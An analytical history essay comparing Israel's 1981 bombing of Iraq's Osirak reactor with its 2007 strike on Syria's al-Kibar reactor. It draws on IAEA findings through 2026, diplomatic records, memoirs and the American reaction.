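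Because the reactor was hidden and generated no electricity, it had very few plausible purposes, and ruling out the alternatives was a sound basis for thinking that Syria wanted plutonium for weapons. This reasoning could not show how close Syria was to having a weapon, because that depended on parts of the programme that nobody had found. Bush and Olmert agreed that the reactor was dangerous but disagreed about what to do.

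### The early sceptics

For more than seven months after the raid, the public had only leaks from American and Israeli officials and commercial satellite images. The Institute for Science and International Security located the site in October 2007 and cautiously supported the idea that it had been a reactor. According to NTI, Joseph Cirincione, an American nonproliferation expert, and Mohamed ElBaradei, then director general of the IAEA, were sceptical.

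Their doubts were reasonable. The images showed a large, box-shaped building, and American intelligence analysts with better images had not been able to identify it from the outside either. The United States had also been wrong about Iraq's weapons before invading in 2003, as Syria quickly pointed out. The specialist blog Arms Control Wonk jokingly called the building the "Box on the Euphrates". Its post *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded "Well, finally, some evidence" when newspapers reported that Congress would see photographs of a reactor vessel.

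Assad's own arguments were weaker. According to al-bab's *UN agency accuses former Syrian regime of covert nuclear activities* (2026), he told the BBC that the site was a military building under construction, that it had no air defences, and that there had been no radiation after the attack. But an unfuelled reactor would not have released radiation, and air defences would have drawn attention to a building that Syria was trying to hide. If the building had been innocent, Assad could have invited journalists to look at the ruins, but he had the site cleared.

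Once the photographs were public, the serious doubts were about whether the reactor was meant for weapons. The Washington Times (2008) reported that independent analysts had little confidence that Syria meant to build a bomb, given the lack of a reprocessing plant. Intelligence officials made the same point, so the sceptics, though wrong to doubt that the site was a reactor, were close to the official assessment of its purpose.

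### What Syria removed and what inspectors found

Syria began clearing the site within days of the raid, often at night or under tarpaulins. Workers took out equipment and on 10 October 2007 blew up what remained of the building. By the end of the month they had covered the debris with earth, and later they put up a new metal building on top. For a while the demolition helped American analysts, because it stripped away the lighter structure and exposed thick concrete rooms where a gas-cooled reactor would have its vessel, its heat exchangers and probably its spent-fuel pool.

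The IAEA did not receive the American information until April 2008, seven months after the attack. On 2 May it asked to visit al-Kibar and three other locations that some governments had linked to the reactor. Syria let inspectors into al-Kibar for one day, 23 June, and kept them out of the other three. Satellite images showed that those three locations were landscaped and large containers were removed from them soon after the request, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2008).

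At al-Kibar, the inspectors took samples that contained particles of natural uranium. The uranium had been chemically processed, so it had not come from the soil. Syria replied that it must have come from Israeli missiles, and that one sample contained three particles while four others from within 30 metres contained none. Uranium munitions normally use depleted uranium, which contains less uranium-235 than natural uranium. In a follow-up report, the IAEA (2009) judged Syria's explanation improbable because the particles had the wrong isotopes, chemistry and shape for such munitions. Israel denied being the source but gave the agency no details of its weapons.

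The uranium particles suggested that the building was a reactor but did not prove it. Syria had not yet loaded any fuel there, and the IAEA could not determine how the uranium had arrived. In November 2008 the agency said it could not exclude a non-nuclear use for the building. It complained that the "unilateral use of force" and the delay in receiving information had severely hampered its work.

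The water pipes were better evidence. Syria claimed that the pumps at the river supplied a civilian water-treatment plant about five kilometres away. In its May report, the IAEA (2011) found that the pumps were not connected to the plant before the bombing. One pipe carried river water to the building and another returned it downstream, as a reactor needs for cooling. After the bombing, Syria removed sections of the return pipe and laid a new one to the treatment plant. Syria had also argued that the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but inspectors saw every pump running and found buried high-voltage equipment.

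Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that builders add to concrete to block radiation, raised further questions. Its atomic energy commission bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006. Syria said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The commission cancelled the remaining deliveries after Israel destroyed the building.

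Inspectors also pursued a smaller matter at Syria's declared research reactor, where they had found uranium that did not match its records. Syria eventually attributed the uranium to experiments with tens of grams of material made from yellowcake produced at Homs. It let the inspectors visit Homs, and they found nothing that contradicted this explanation. But Syria had stopped cooperating on al-Kibar after inspectors visited the site in June 2008.

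### "Very likely" and the vote of 2011

In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor and that Syria should have declared it. The agency noted that no one can prove absolutely whether a state is complying, so inspectors have to draw reasonable inferences from the evidence they have. They had less evidence than usual at al-Kibar because Israel had bombed the building and Syria had buried it.

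On 9 June the agency's board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent, according to Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims*. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against. Some delegations from non-aligned countries thought that the agency's phrase "very likely" was not the same as knowing, Arms Control Wonk (2011) reported. In its resolution, the IAEA's board (2011) sent the case to the UN Security Council, where Russia and China each had a veto.

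The agency could have demanded access beyond routine visits through a "special inspection", but it never did so in Syria. A refusal would have strengthened the case against Assad, but inspectors would still have been kept out. The civil war then made the site harder to reach. The Islamic State group held it from 2015 until 2017, and for years nobody outside Syria knew where any remaining uranium was.

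### The fuel behind the walls

In 2024, before his government fell that December, Assad finally allowed inspectors to take samples at the three related locations. At one, they found many particles of processed natural uranium. *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (Shetty, 2025) reports that some were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past* (Stricker and Sharawi, 2026) identifies the location as Marj as-Sultan. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, agreed in June 2025 to give the IAEA unrestricted access, though his government said it had no information that could explain the uranium.

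The larger discovery came from a store that Israel had watched for about two years under the name "Site 99". Israeli aircraft had bombed its entrances shortly after Assad's fall. In mid-2026 Israel detected movement nearby and suspected that the new government was trying to reach the nuclear material inside, according to Axios' *U.S. brokers secret deal on clandestine Syrian nuclear site* (2026). Syrian officials said they had not known it was there. The United States asked Israel to hold back and brought in the IAEA. On 17 July Syria wrote to the agency to declare a previously unknown site, apparently this one, although Stricker and Sharawi were not sure.

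Grossi visited Syria in August. He said his inspectors had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the uranium, and that they found boxes scattered around (Liechtenstein, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reported that they saw large quantities of graphite linked to al-Kibar at another location. Meanwhile, Syrian crews were excavating al-Kibar. When inspectors returned on 29 August, the crews had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the agency found consistent with a reactor's.

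The IAEA reported its results to member states on 1 September. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the hidden store held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which 55 tonnes were finished fuel rods and the rest scrap and waste. Syria had made the fuel itself at an undeclared plant, according to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026). This answered a question that the American officials could not answer in 2008.

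Albright's figures for Yongbyon imply a core of about 50 tonnes, so Syria had enough rods to fill a similar reactor once, with a little left over. His institute had been warning for more than a decade that about 50 tonnes of uranium might be unaccounted for in Syria. Clad rods in this quantity have no obvious purpose except to fuel a reactor like the one at al-Kibar. Together with the cooling system, they leave very little doubt that the site was a reactor, which the 2011 assessment had called only "very likely".

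On 9 September the board unanimously ended the non-compliance case, as Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia had proposed, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear* (2026). By then Syria had supplied the missing declarations and accepted cameras at the store. The board asked Grossi to keep reporting on the excavation and other work. The *Statement by the Nordic and Baltic States* (2026) from Denmark's Ministry of Foreign Affairs noted that some sample results were still outstanding.

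### Reprocessing, North Korea and the source of the uranium

Grossi would not judge Assad's intentions, but he described the reactor as "very efficient in the production of fissile material" that could go directly into nuclear weapons. He was right about the design, but it does not settle what Assad wanted, since Britain's Calder Hall produced both plutonium for weapons and electricity for the public. Al-Kibar had no means of generating electricity, which is stronger evidence of a military purpose than the design of its core.

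The agency's findings on reprocessing are even stronger evidence. The Associated Press reported that one of the three related locations had served as a temporary store for construction materials and for "planned reprocessing activities". Some countries reprocess fuel to use the plutonium in power stations, but Syria had none that could use it. If the American officials had known of such plans in 2008, they could hardly have kept their confidence in a weapons programme at "low". But the IAEA has not reported a completed reprocessing facility, any separated plutonium or any work on a warhead, so it is still unknown how close Syria was to a usable bomb in 2007.

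The evidence for North Korea's part in the project still comes mostly from American and Israeli intelligence. Another former director at the Syrian research centre has said that North Korea supplied most of the expertise and design, but Grossi said that the board had not asked him to investigate the connection further (Zappei and Colborne, 2026, *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete*). The Institute for Science and International Security complained that the agency's report did not supply the missing information about North Korean cooperation or the full reprocessing project. The evidence that Iran helped pay for the reactor is weaker. Bergman writes that it did, but that Israeli and American intelligence disagreed about whether Iran knew what its money was for.

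The IAEA has not publicly established where the uranium came from. In *Syria*, Britain's statement to the board, Farrey (2026) asked for further updates on its origin. Syria produced yellowcake at Homs as a by-product of purifying phosphoric acid, but inspectors who visited in 2004 saw only hundreds of kilograms. That is far too little for 73 tonnes of uranium metal, so Syria must have either produced much more than the inspectors saw or obtained uranium from abroad.

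## From diplomacy and sabotage to the two air strikes

Israel first raised Iraq's reactor with the French government in April 1975 and bombed it six years later. It bombed al-Kibar only six months after Prime Minister Olmert received the photographs from inside the building. Iraq had bought openly from France and Italy, so Israel could lobby their governments and delay deliveries. Syria was building in secret with North Korea, which Israel had no means of persuading.

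### Protests in Paris, Rome and Washington

*Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005), which draws on interviews with senior Israeli policymakers, lists about a dozen Israeli contacts with France over the reactor. At the first, in April 1975, French leaders told Foreign Minister Yigal Allon that France would act as if it had signed the NPT, although it had not. In July 1977 Israel's ambassador asked France to send Iraq low-enriched caramel fuel instead of weapons-grade uranium. France replied that caramel was untested and that Iraq had contracted for something else. Six months later the ambassador asked France to delay delivery until caramel was ready, and France refused again.

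The request for caramel fuel was modest, since Iraq would have kept its reactor. Other exchanges were less practical. In January 1979 the French prime minister assured Israel that Saddam Hussein had given up the idea of destroying Israel. In July 1980 Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir told the French ambassador that Israel would hold France solely responsible if Iraq misused the fuel. The ambassador replied that Iraq would be mad to bomb Israel, since it would also kill thousands of Arabs there.

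Israel's appeals to other governments also failed. Shamir sent Italy's foreign minister a handwritten letter about the Italian laboratories, but Italy kept supplying them. West German Chancellor Helmut Schmidt declined to intercede with the French government and said that its promises would have to suffice. Before the Iranian revolution, Israel asked the Shah's government to help raise the alarm about Iraq's reactor. According to Ford, an Iranian official refused because a campaign against it might draw attention to Iran's own nuclear plans.

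Israel placed most hope in the United States. On 17 July 1980 Begin, who had just left hospital, asked the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, to come to his home. He gave Lewis an emotional message asking President Jimmy Carter to stop more enriched uranium from reaching Iraq. Lewis warned Washington that Israel might act alone within six months, possibly by bombing. American diplomats then pressed the French and Italian governments, but when Lewis brought Begin a reassuring reply in August, Begin told him that "Israel does not intend to rely on promises". Lewis (1981) recalled these events in *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, a cable he sent two days after the raid because he suspected that the new administration had never heard of them.

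Lewis gave Begin a last full briefing on 17 December 1980. He said the United States had no hard evidence that Iraq intended to build nuclear weapons, but believed Iraq wanted the option. American and Israeli experts agreed on the main facts but differed slightly over how soon Iraq could explode a device. Lewis also warned that "precipitate action" would badly set back peace in the Middle East. Begin replied that he was still deeply worried.

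The Americans had also known since July that France was secretly irradiating the fuel to make it harder to use in a bomb. It is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis, according to an essay by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, that Shafaq News republished as *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021).

The conversation stopped after December. Carter had lost the November election, and his White House had become reluctant to keep Begin informed, for reasons Lewis could not discover. Lewis had asked for authority to update Begin every two or three months and had urged that someone brief the incoming administration. Neither Begin nor Washington proposed more meetings. Lewis thought this lapse might have contributed to the decision to strike. The Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak* goes further and suggests that Begin probably took Ronald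 Reagan's silence as consent, which is a reasonable guess.

### Sabotage in France and a killing in Paris

While the diplomats talked, saboteurs attacked the project directly. On the night of 5 April 1979, a group of men broke into a factory at La Seyne-sur-Mer, near Toulon, and set off explosives against the reactor core three days before it was due to leave for Iraq. An unknown "French Ecological Group" claimed responsibility, and the police never caught anyone. Time's *Attack*, part of its June 1981 cover story on the Israeli air strike, put the delay at two years. This seems too long, because it would have left only a few months to install the core before the reactor was expected to start.

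On 14 June 1980 an attacker beat Yahia El-Meshad to death in a Paris hotel. Time described El-Meshad, an Egyptian-born scientist, as the head of Iraq's nuclear programme, and Ford writes that he had come to oversee the first delivery of fuel. The only witness, a prostitute, died violently within a month. In August three bombs went off at SNIA Techint, the Italian company that was making Iraq's laboratories. Scientists and technicians received threatening letters signed by a "Committee to Safeguard the Islamic Revolution".

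Many writers attribute all of this to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The National Security Archive's essay states as fact, without giving evidence, that Israel sabotaged the core and assassinated El-Meshad. Time reported only that the French suspected Mossad of both acts. Ford writes that the international press immediately blamed Mossad for the killing, but that the French authorities were unconvinced. He lists the attacks under "covert Israeli actions" but warns that some may have had nothing to do with Israel.

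Israel is the most likely culprit in the sabotage. It had a motive, and an Israeli official boasted to Time that its intelligence included the reactor's engineering blueprints. The evidence linking Israel to El-Meshad's killing is weaker, and the case that it was behind the letters and the Italian bombs rests mostly on who stood to gain. The attacks did not stop the project. France shipped the core after repairs, and the first fuel reached Iraq in the month El-Meshad died.

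### Iran's failed raid

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, and Iran attacked the nuclear centre on the 30th. Four Phantom jets refuelled near the border and crossed into Iraq high enough for Iraqi radar to detect them. Two then dropped low and turned towards Tuwaitha while the other two flew on as a distraction. The CIA reported the next day that the bombs had hit "only secondary buildings", according to Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Eyewitnesses in a later magazine account described two bombs bouncing off the reactor dome.

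The raid affected the people at the site more than the reactor. Most of the French and Italian technicians left, and work stopped for months. Some Iraqis and journalists blamed Israel, and on 5 October Begin told Lewis, unprompted, that Israel had not done it.

The embassy had reported on 29 September that Israel was tempted to bomb the reactor under cover of the war, and had described how it might do so. Looking back in 1981, Lewis was convinced that Israel had been about to strike, called off the attack when Iran bombed the reactor first, and shelved the plan until the technicians returned. However, Time and Ford date the cabinet's approval to October, after the Iranian raid. Either the air force was preparing before the cabinet had approved a strike, or Lewis read too much into the hints he was getting.

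Unredacted also repeats an Iranian story that a Phantom photographed the reactor in November and that Iran gave the pictures to Israel. The blog calls the pictures crucial to the later raid, but the story has no traceable source. Israel hardly needed the pictures, since it already had the blueprints and, according to Time, had flown its own aircraft over the site in September.

### The cabinet and the election

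Begin had told his cabinet in late 1977 that no hostile state in the region could be allowed to threaten Israel with nuclear weapons, and the air force began studying a long-range attack that year. By the autumn of 1980 he was both prime minister and defence minister, because Ezer Weizman had resigned from the defence post. Ford thinks this meant ministers heard less dissent.

Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, Interior Minister Yosef Burg and Education Minister Zevulun Hammer opposed attacking Osirak because they feared for relations with the United States. Ariel Sharon, then agriculture minister, and Shamir supported an attack. According to Time, an intelligence report helped start the debate by warning that Iraq might be able to begin making two or three small nuclear weapons within a year. At a meeting on 14 October, Begin favoured attacking but wanted to talk further with the French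 and the Americans. Then Israel's ambassador in Washington told him that Iraq had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. Begin called an emergency meeting, and the cabinet agreed in principle to destroy the reactor.

The figure of 30 kilograms is questionable. It is more than twice what France had delivered, and Iraq came close to it only if the ambassador counted the less enriched fuel in its Soviet-built reactor. Senior military and intelligence officials doubted that the attack was necessary, and Ford reports that most of their evidence pointed to 1985 as the earliest date for an Iraqi weapon. The cabinet therefore based its decision on a more alarming assessment than many of its own experts accepted.

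Israel set five dates for the attack, the first in November 1980. Another was 10 May 1981, the day of the French presidential election. When the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, heard of this, he wrote to Begin by hand, partly in code, urging him not to go ahead. Peres warned that Israel would be isolated and would "lay herself open to similar attacks", according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*. He must have been thinking of Israel's own reactor at Dimona, whose construction he had organised in the 1950s. He also reported that François Mitterrand, who won the election that day, had agreed to restrict nuclear exports and deserved a chance to do so.

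Begin published the letter after the raid to show that Peres would have let Iraq keep its reactor. Peres said he had objected only to the date of the raid. Begin's argument was stronger, because a warning about isolation and retaliation applies on any date.

The dates do not support the charge that Begin bombed Iraq to win the Israeli election of 30 June 1981. His Likud party was behind in the polls in May, and Ford concludes that domestic politics was his main reason for ordering the strike. But the cabinet approved the attack in October 1980, when the election was still scheduled for November 1981, and the first attempt was to follow within weeks. Begin had also been pressing Lewis about the reactor since July 1980.

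According to The Jerusalem Post's *Striking Osirak*, Begin admitted that he scheduled the raid before the election because he expected Peres to shelve it if Labor won. Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff who spoke for Labor, pointed out that Begin would have stayed in office for several months even if he lost, so he could have waited until July. But a defeated prime minister would have found it much harder to order such an attack, and Begin believed the reactor might be running by July.

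### How firm was the deadline?

Israel expected the reactor to start in early July or early September 1981. It argued in its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981) that no Israeli government could have bombed the reactor once it was "hot", because fallout would have harmed tens of thousands of people in Baghdad.

Gur said he had information that the reactor was further from completion than this. But Lewis, who was not defending the raid, told Washington that American analysts shared the Israeli assessment that the reactor was essentially ready to run once its operators received and installed more fuel. Lewis thought the argument about a narrow window was credible to anyone who accepted Begin's premise that an Iraqi weapons capability within one to three years would be an unacceptable risk to Israel.

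The argument has two weaknesses. First, Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the wreck in December 1982, disputed the claim that bombing a running reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad, and an attack soon after start-up would have released far less radioactive material than one after months of operation. Second, France, where Mitterrand had taken office on 21 May, still had to send the fuel, and a delay in one shipment would have pushed back Israel's deadline.

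Labor wanted to use that chance. Begin had reason to doubt it. *First Strike* (1987), by the Israeli journalist Shlomo Nakdimon, reports that France's new foreign minister said on 26 May that the government would honour the agreements it had inherited. France had also answered Israel with assurances for six years. Even so, Israel struck less than three weeks into the new president's term, before he had refused anything.

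### Sixteen bombs on Osirak

Israeli planners first considered sending commandos. More than 200 people would have had to cross about 1,000 kilometres of mostly open desert with helicopters and heavy transport aircraft, fight the guards and get out. The planners expected casualties among the commandos, the Iraqis and the foreign scientists. They chose an air strike instead.

The planners chose new American F-16s with unguided bombs, although the pilots would have to fly almost over the reactor to drop them. The air force's older Phantoms could release guided weapons from a distance, but they barely had the range, and cloud over the target might have spoiled the guidance. The F-16 pilots practised for about nine months, diving at a radar dome in the Negev desert that looked like the reactor building. At first only three of them knew the target.

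Eight F-16s and six F-15s left Etzion air base in the Sinai on the afternoon of Sunday 7 June. They flew for an hour and a half across Jordanian and Saudi airspace at about 100 feet and 360 knots, with radios and radars silent. King Hussein of Jordan saw them. Richard Viets, who arrived as American ambassador to Jordan days later, recalled in an oral history for ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats, that the king had been flying his own plane near Aqaba. Hussein guessed where the jets were going and radioed an order to warn Iraq, but the message never reached the air control centre in Amman. Ford's map of the route instead shows the jets passing over the king's yacht.

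Near Baghdad the F-15s climbed to watch for Iraqi fighters and jam radars. The F-16s pulled up in pairs, rolled over and dived at the dome. Each dropped two 2,000-pound bombs with slightly delayed fuses, so they would break through before exploding. The pilots had to release the bombs above 3,800 feet, because bombs dropped from lower would not arm. The attack took less than two minutes, and all the aircraft returned. Of the 16 bombs, 14 landed within 30 feet of the centre of the reactor.

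Begin's ministers were at his home by then. *Time* reported that an aide had invited each of them to a five o'clock meeting and that each thought he was the only guest. Most of them learned about the attack while it was under way, according to *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981). They had approved an attack in principle months before but had no part in choosing the day.

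The Israeli government said it had chosen a Sunday for the Osirak strike so that the 100 to 150 foreign experts would be off duty, and that none of them was hurt. Most did have the day off, but one French engineer and ten Iraqi soldiers died.

### What the Begin doctrine claimed

In its statement after the raid, the Israeli government declared that "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" for use against Israel's people, a sentence that became the Begin doctrine. It added that it would defend its citizens "in time" and with every means it had. The Jerusalem Post recounts that Begin then told the American network CBS that the raid would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel" and that every later prime minister would act the same way in similar circumstances.

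Israel was asserting a very broad right to stop an enemy from developing a weapon, long before the enemy could use one. The government did not say how it would identify an enemy, how strong the evidence had to be or whether it had to try diplomacy first. It also left out the IAEA, whose inspectors had found no breach in Iraq. The words cover chemical and biological weapons too, although Israel has not applied them that way. Syria had a chemical arsenal in 2007, but Israel bombed only the reactor.

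Later writers have narrowed the doctrine in different ways. Ford applies it to a neighbouring state at war with Israel that builds a threatening reactor, which would exclude Iraq because it does not border Israel. Amos Yadlin, in INSS's *The Begin Doctrine* (2018), limits it to hostile countries that call for Israel's destruction and seek a military nuclear capability. Yadlin flew one of the F-16s in 1981 and ran military intelligence in 2007, which gives him unusual authority on the subject but also an interest in defending both raids.

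To support its case, the government claimed in its statement that, after Iran's raid, Saddam Hussein had called the reactor a weapon against Israel alone. Begin read out a similar line from a Baghdad newspaper, which Ford attributes to Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister. Within two weeks, Israel's foreign ministry told its embassies to stop using the quotation because it had no proof that any Iraqi leader had said it, according to JTA's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics*.

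The government said nothing about Israel's own nuclear weapons. This was consistent with its policy of nuclear opacity, and it also avoided the question of why those weapons could not deter Iraq as American weapons deterred the Soviet Union. According to the scholar Uri Bar-Joseph, whom Ford quotes, Israeli leaders thought stable deterrence was unlikely in the Middle East because Israel was so vulnerable and because of the nature of regimes like Saddam's. Begin, whose parents the Nazis had murdered, explained this view in terms of the Holocaust. He was not willing to rely on an enemy's caution when Israel was so small.

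Shamir (1981) came closest to discussing Israel's own nuclear weapons in October, when he supported the idea of a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East in *Address to the United Nations General Assembly by Foreign Minister Shamir*. Israel would have to give up its weapons to join. Until such a zone existed, the doctrine of preventive strikes preserved an Israeli nuclear monopoly that Israel did not acknowledge.

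### Whether later governments felt bound

No law obliges an Israeli prime minister to follow the Begin doctrine, which Yadlin calls "unofficial". Begin himself treated it flexibly. When a reporter asked in June 1981 whether Libya might be next, he called Muammar Qaddafi a lunatic and said Israel would deal with him "another time". Israel never bombed Libya's nuclear programme, and Qaddafi gave it up in 2003 under American and British pressure. Iran's enrichment plants became public in 2002, but Israel did not bomb them until June 2025.

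In Yadlin's own account of 2007, ministers and generals argued over whether to attack Syria's reactor, as they had over Iraq's, rather than simply carrying out a standing order. He lists their reasons for holding back. An attack could fail, bring sanctions or start a war. It might delay the enemy by only a few years, or make him try harder. A gentler solution might turn up if Israel waited. The doctrine has worked more as a strong presumption than as a rule. It makes inaction hard for a prime minister to defend, but leaves open when to attack and whether somebody else might do it first.

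### Olmert asks Bush to bomb al-Kibar

In the spring of 2007, Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy the al-Kibar reactor, and Bush refused. Several of the Americans involved later described the argument in their memoirs, which they wrote knowing that Israel's raid had succeeded and had not started a war.

In *Decision Points* (2010), Bush writes that his team considered three options. American aircraft could easily destroy the building, but he expected a severe reaction if the United States bombed a sovereign country without warning or public justification. A covert team could blow it up, but the CIA and the military thought it too risky to get the team and enough explosives in and out of Syria. Or the United States could reveal the reactor to the world and demand that Assad dismantle it under IAEA supervision, keeping force in reserve in case he refused.

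Vice President Dick Cheney wanted an American air strike. He writes in *In My Time* (2011) that it would have shown Syria, North Korea and Iran that the United States was serious about its warnings against spreading nuclear technology. After Cheney made his case at a June meeting, Bush asked whether anyone agreed with the vice president, and nobody raised a hand.

Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, and Robert Gates, the defence secretary, favoured exposing the reactor and issuing an ultimatum. Rice feared another regional war a year after Israel had fought Hezbollah in Lebanon. Gates argues in *Duty* (2014) that the United States should not make a surprise attack on a country that had not attacked it, especially after its mistakes about Iraq's weapons. He also resented Olmert for offering Washington only one solution. Elliott Abrams, who handled the Middle East at the National Security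 Council, preferred that Israel do the bombing. In *Tested by Zion* (2013) he explains that success would restore Israel's reputation after the Lebanon war, and that he expected Assad to stall the IAEA indefinitely.

Bush chose diplomacy after Michael Hayden, the CIA director, gave him the intelligence agencies' findings, including their low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme. In July Bush told Olmert of his decision and said he could not justify an attack unless his own agencies said Syria had a weapons programme. Olmert replied that this was unacceptable to Israel.

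Cheney and Bush disagree about how much weight that assessment should have had. Cheney thought the failure over Iraq had made his colleagues too cautious about evidence that was good this time. The later discoveries in Syria support him on the evidence. But Bush would have had to defend an American attack in public with an intelligence finding that contained the word "low".

The memoirs conflict more sharply over what Bush allowed Israel to do. Bush writes that Olmert did not ask for a green light and that he did not give one. Officials told reporters the same thing when they released the photographs in April 2008. Gates, who had urged Bush to press Israel not to attack, thinks Bush in effect gave permission by not doing so. Both men agree that Olmert made it clear he would not accept the diplomatic plan and that Bush did not try to stop him, which fits Gates's description better.

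### The raid on al-Kibar

Israel worried that Syria might retaliate. Iraq in 1981 had no border with Israel and no missiles that could reach it, and it was already at war with Iran. Syria in 2007 bordered Israel and had missiles and chemical weapons, and Yadlin thinks Hezbollah's performance in Lebanon had given Syria confidence. So Israel planned a small attack that it would not announce. If nobody claimed the raid, Assad could pretend little had happened and would be under less pressure to respond.

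On 5 September the security cabinet approved the strike and left the timing to Olmert, Defence Minister Ehud Barak and Foreign Minister Tzipi Livni, who chose that night, according to the journalist David Makovsky's *The Silent Strike* (2012). By Makovsky's count, four F-15s and four F-16s flew up the Mediterranean coast and along the Syrian-Turkish border while Israel jammed Syrian air defences, then dropped about 17 tons of bombs. When the Israeli military acknowledged the raid in 2018, it also described a mission by F-15s and F-16s, lasting about four hours.

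Yadlin considers the al-Kibar strike much easier than the one he flew in 1981, when Iraq's air defences were on high alert and the Israeli pilots had no guided bombs and could not refuel in the air. He writes that both attacks were "without casualties", which can only refer to Israelis, because eleven people died at Osirak. Syria has never published a reliable count for al-Kibar.

Israel had also planned to stay silent in 1981. Yadlin writes that Begin dropped the plan and claimed responsibility for the raid, apparently because of the coming election. If Olmert had claimed the 2007 strike, a Syrian response would have been much more likely.

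### The two decisions compared

| | Osirak, 1981 | Al-Kibar, 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Start-up expected in July or September, once France sent more fuel | Reactor nearly complete, with fuel made in Syria |
| Certainty | Declared reactor, disputed purpose | Hidden reactor, few plausible uses except weapons |
| Alternatives tried | Six years of diplomacy and probably sabotage | Request for an American strike |
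| Warning to Washington | Strong hints to Carter's officials in 1980, no notice of the raid | Reactor and Israel's intentions discussed with Bush himself |

Israel had a better case for urgency in 2007 than in 1981. No foreign supplier could hold back Syria's fuel, and no inspectors would have been present when the reactor started. The evidence of a military purpose was stronger than it had been for Osirak, although the Americans would not say with confidence that the Syrian reactor was meant for weapons.

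Israel pursued alternatives to bombing more fully before the 1981 strike than before the 2007 one, at least until Mitterrand's election. It never tested the American ultimatum in 2007, for a practical reason. Iraq already knew that Israel might attack, so years of public protest gave away little. In Syria, trying diplomacy first would have made a later strike more dangerous, because exposing the reactor would have told Assad that Israel had found it. He could then have moved air defences or foreign civilians to the site, and he could no longer have pretended after a strike that nothing important had been there. Assad's long obstruction of the IAEA after the raid suggests that diplomacy would also have been slow, though he might have yielded sooner with the reactor still standing and American bombers in reserve.

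Washington was partly responsible for its own ignorance in 1981. A week after the attack, Feith and Allen (1981), in *Diplomatic Background to Israeli Raid on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor*, told Reagan that the State Department had known of Israel's "determination to resort to force if diplomacy failed". They warned him that Israel might publish the record to contradict him if his public statements did not reflect this. Washington was better informed in 2007. Yadlin writes that Israel informed its key allies beforehand, but does not say which ones or how much it told them. Bush may not have known exactly when Israel would strike, but he had seen the photographs, refused to attack and heard from Olmert that Israel would not accept his alternative.

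## How allies and international bodies responded

In June 1981 all 15 members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, Britain and France, condemned Israel for bombing Osirak, but none of those three governments backed heavy punishment. After the al-Kibar raid in 2007, very few governments condemned Israel and none punished it.

### Washington's choice in June 1981

The Osirak raid caught Reagan's officials unprepared. When the news came in, national security adviser Richard Allen was at home in Virginia, he recalled in *Reagan's Secure Line* (2010), and Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger was with the British ambassador. The ambassador cabled London that Weinberger thought Begin "must have taken leave of his senses", according to HuffPost UK's *National Archive Files*. Reagan wrote in his diary, "I swear I believe Armageddon is near."

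The United States was Israel's main arms supplier, and American law allowed a severe response. Israel had bought its F-16s on condition that it use them against its neighbours only in legitimate self-defence. In *Israeli Strike*, a memorandum for Allen, Kimmitt (1981) explained that the Arms Export Control Act required the administration to tell Congress promptly if a substantial violation of such a condition "may have occurred". If President Reagan, or Congress by joint resolution, determined that one had occurred, arms deliveries and military credits to Israel had to stop.

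Allen's staff advised leniency toward Israel. On 9 June Tanter (1981), in *Israel's Air Strike on Iraq's Nuclear Facility*, recommended a "middle course of action" that would distance Washington from the raid without extreme measures to punish Israel. Feith (1981), in *Israeli Raid on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, opposed rebuking Israel without "an equally emphatic rebuke of Iraq". In the memorandum he later drafted for Allen's signature, Feith reminded Reagan that Iraqi officials had told the Americans in August 1980 that Iraq had been at war with Israel since 1948.

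At a National Security Council meeting, Weinberger demanded an end to all military aid to Israel, according to the Israeli Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Telegram from Washington embassy to Foreign Office* (1981). The telegram records what Secretary of State Alexander Haig told Israel's ambassador, Ephraim Evron, on 10 June. Haig and Allen had opposed Weinberger, and the meeting had agreed to hold back only four F-16s. Haig, who had promised Evron the previous morning that there would be no punishment, complained that Weinberger had forced the issue by having the Pentagon announce that it was considering a freeze. Haig was blaming a rival, so his account may be unfair to Weinberger, but another contact also told the Israelis that Weinberger favoured a tough line.

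Haig gave Evron a second reason for delaying the jets, a severe personal message to Reagan from Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Sadat had met Begin three days before the raid and now had to deny that he had colluded in it. *Cable from Indian Embassy Baghdad to Foreign Ministry in Delhi* (1981) reports a similar story from an Egyptian diplomat, who said that Reagan had held back the jets at Sadat's insistence. The Indians thought Sadat might have offered in return to continue the peace process with Israel. If so, Reagan delayed the jets partly to reward Egypt for its patience.

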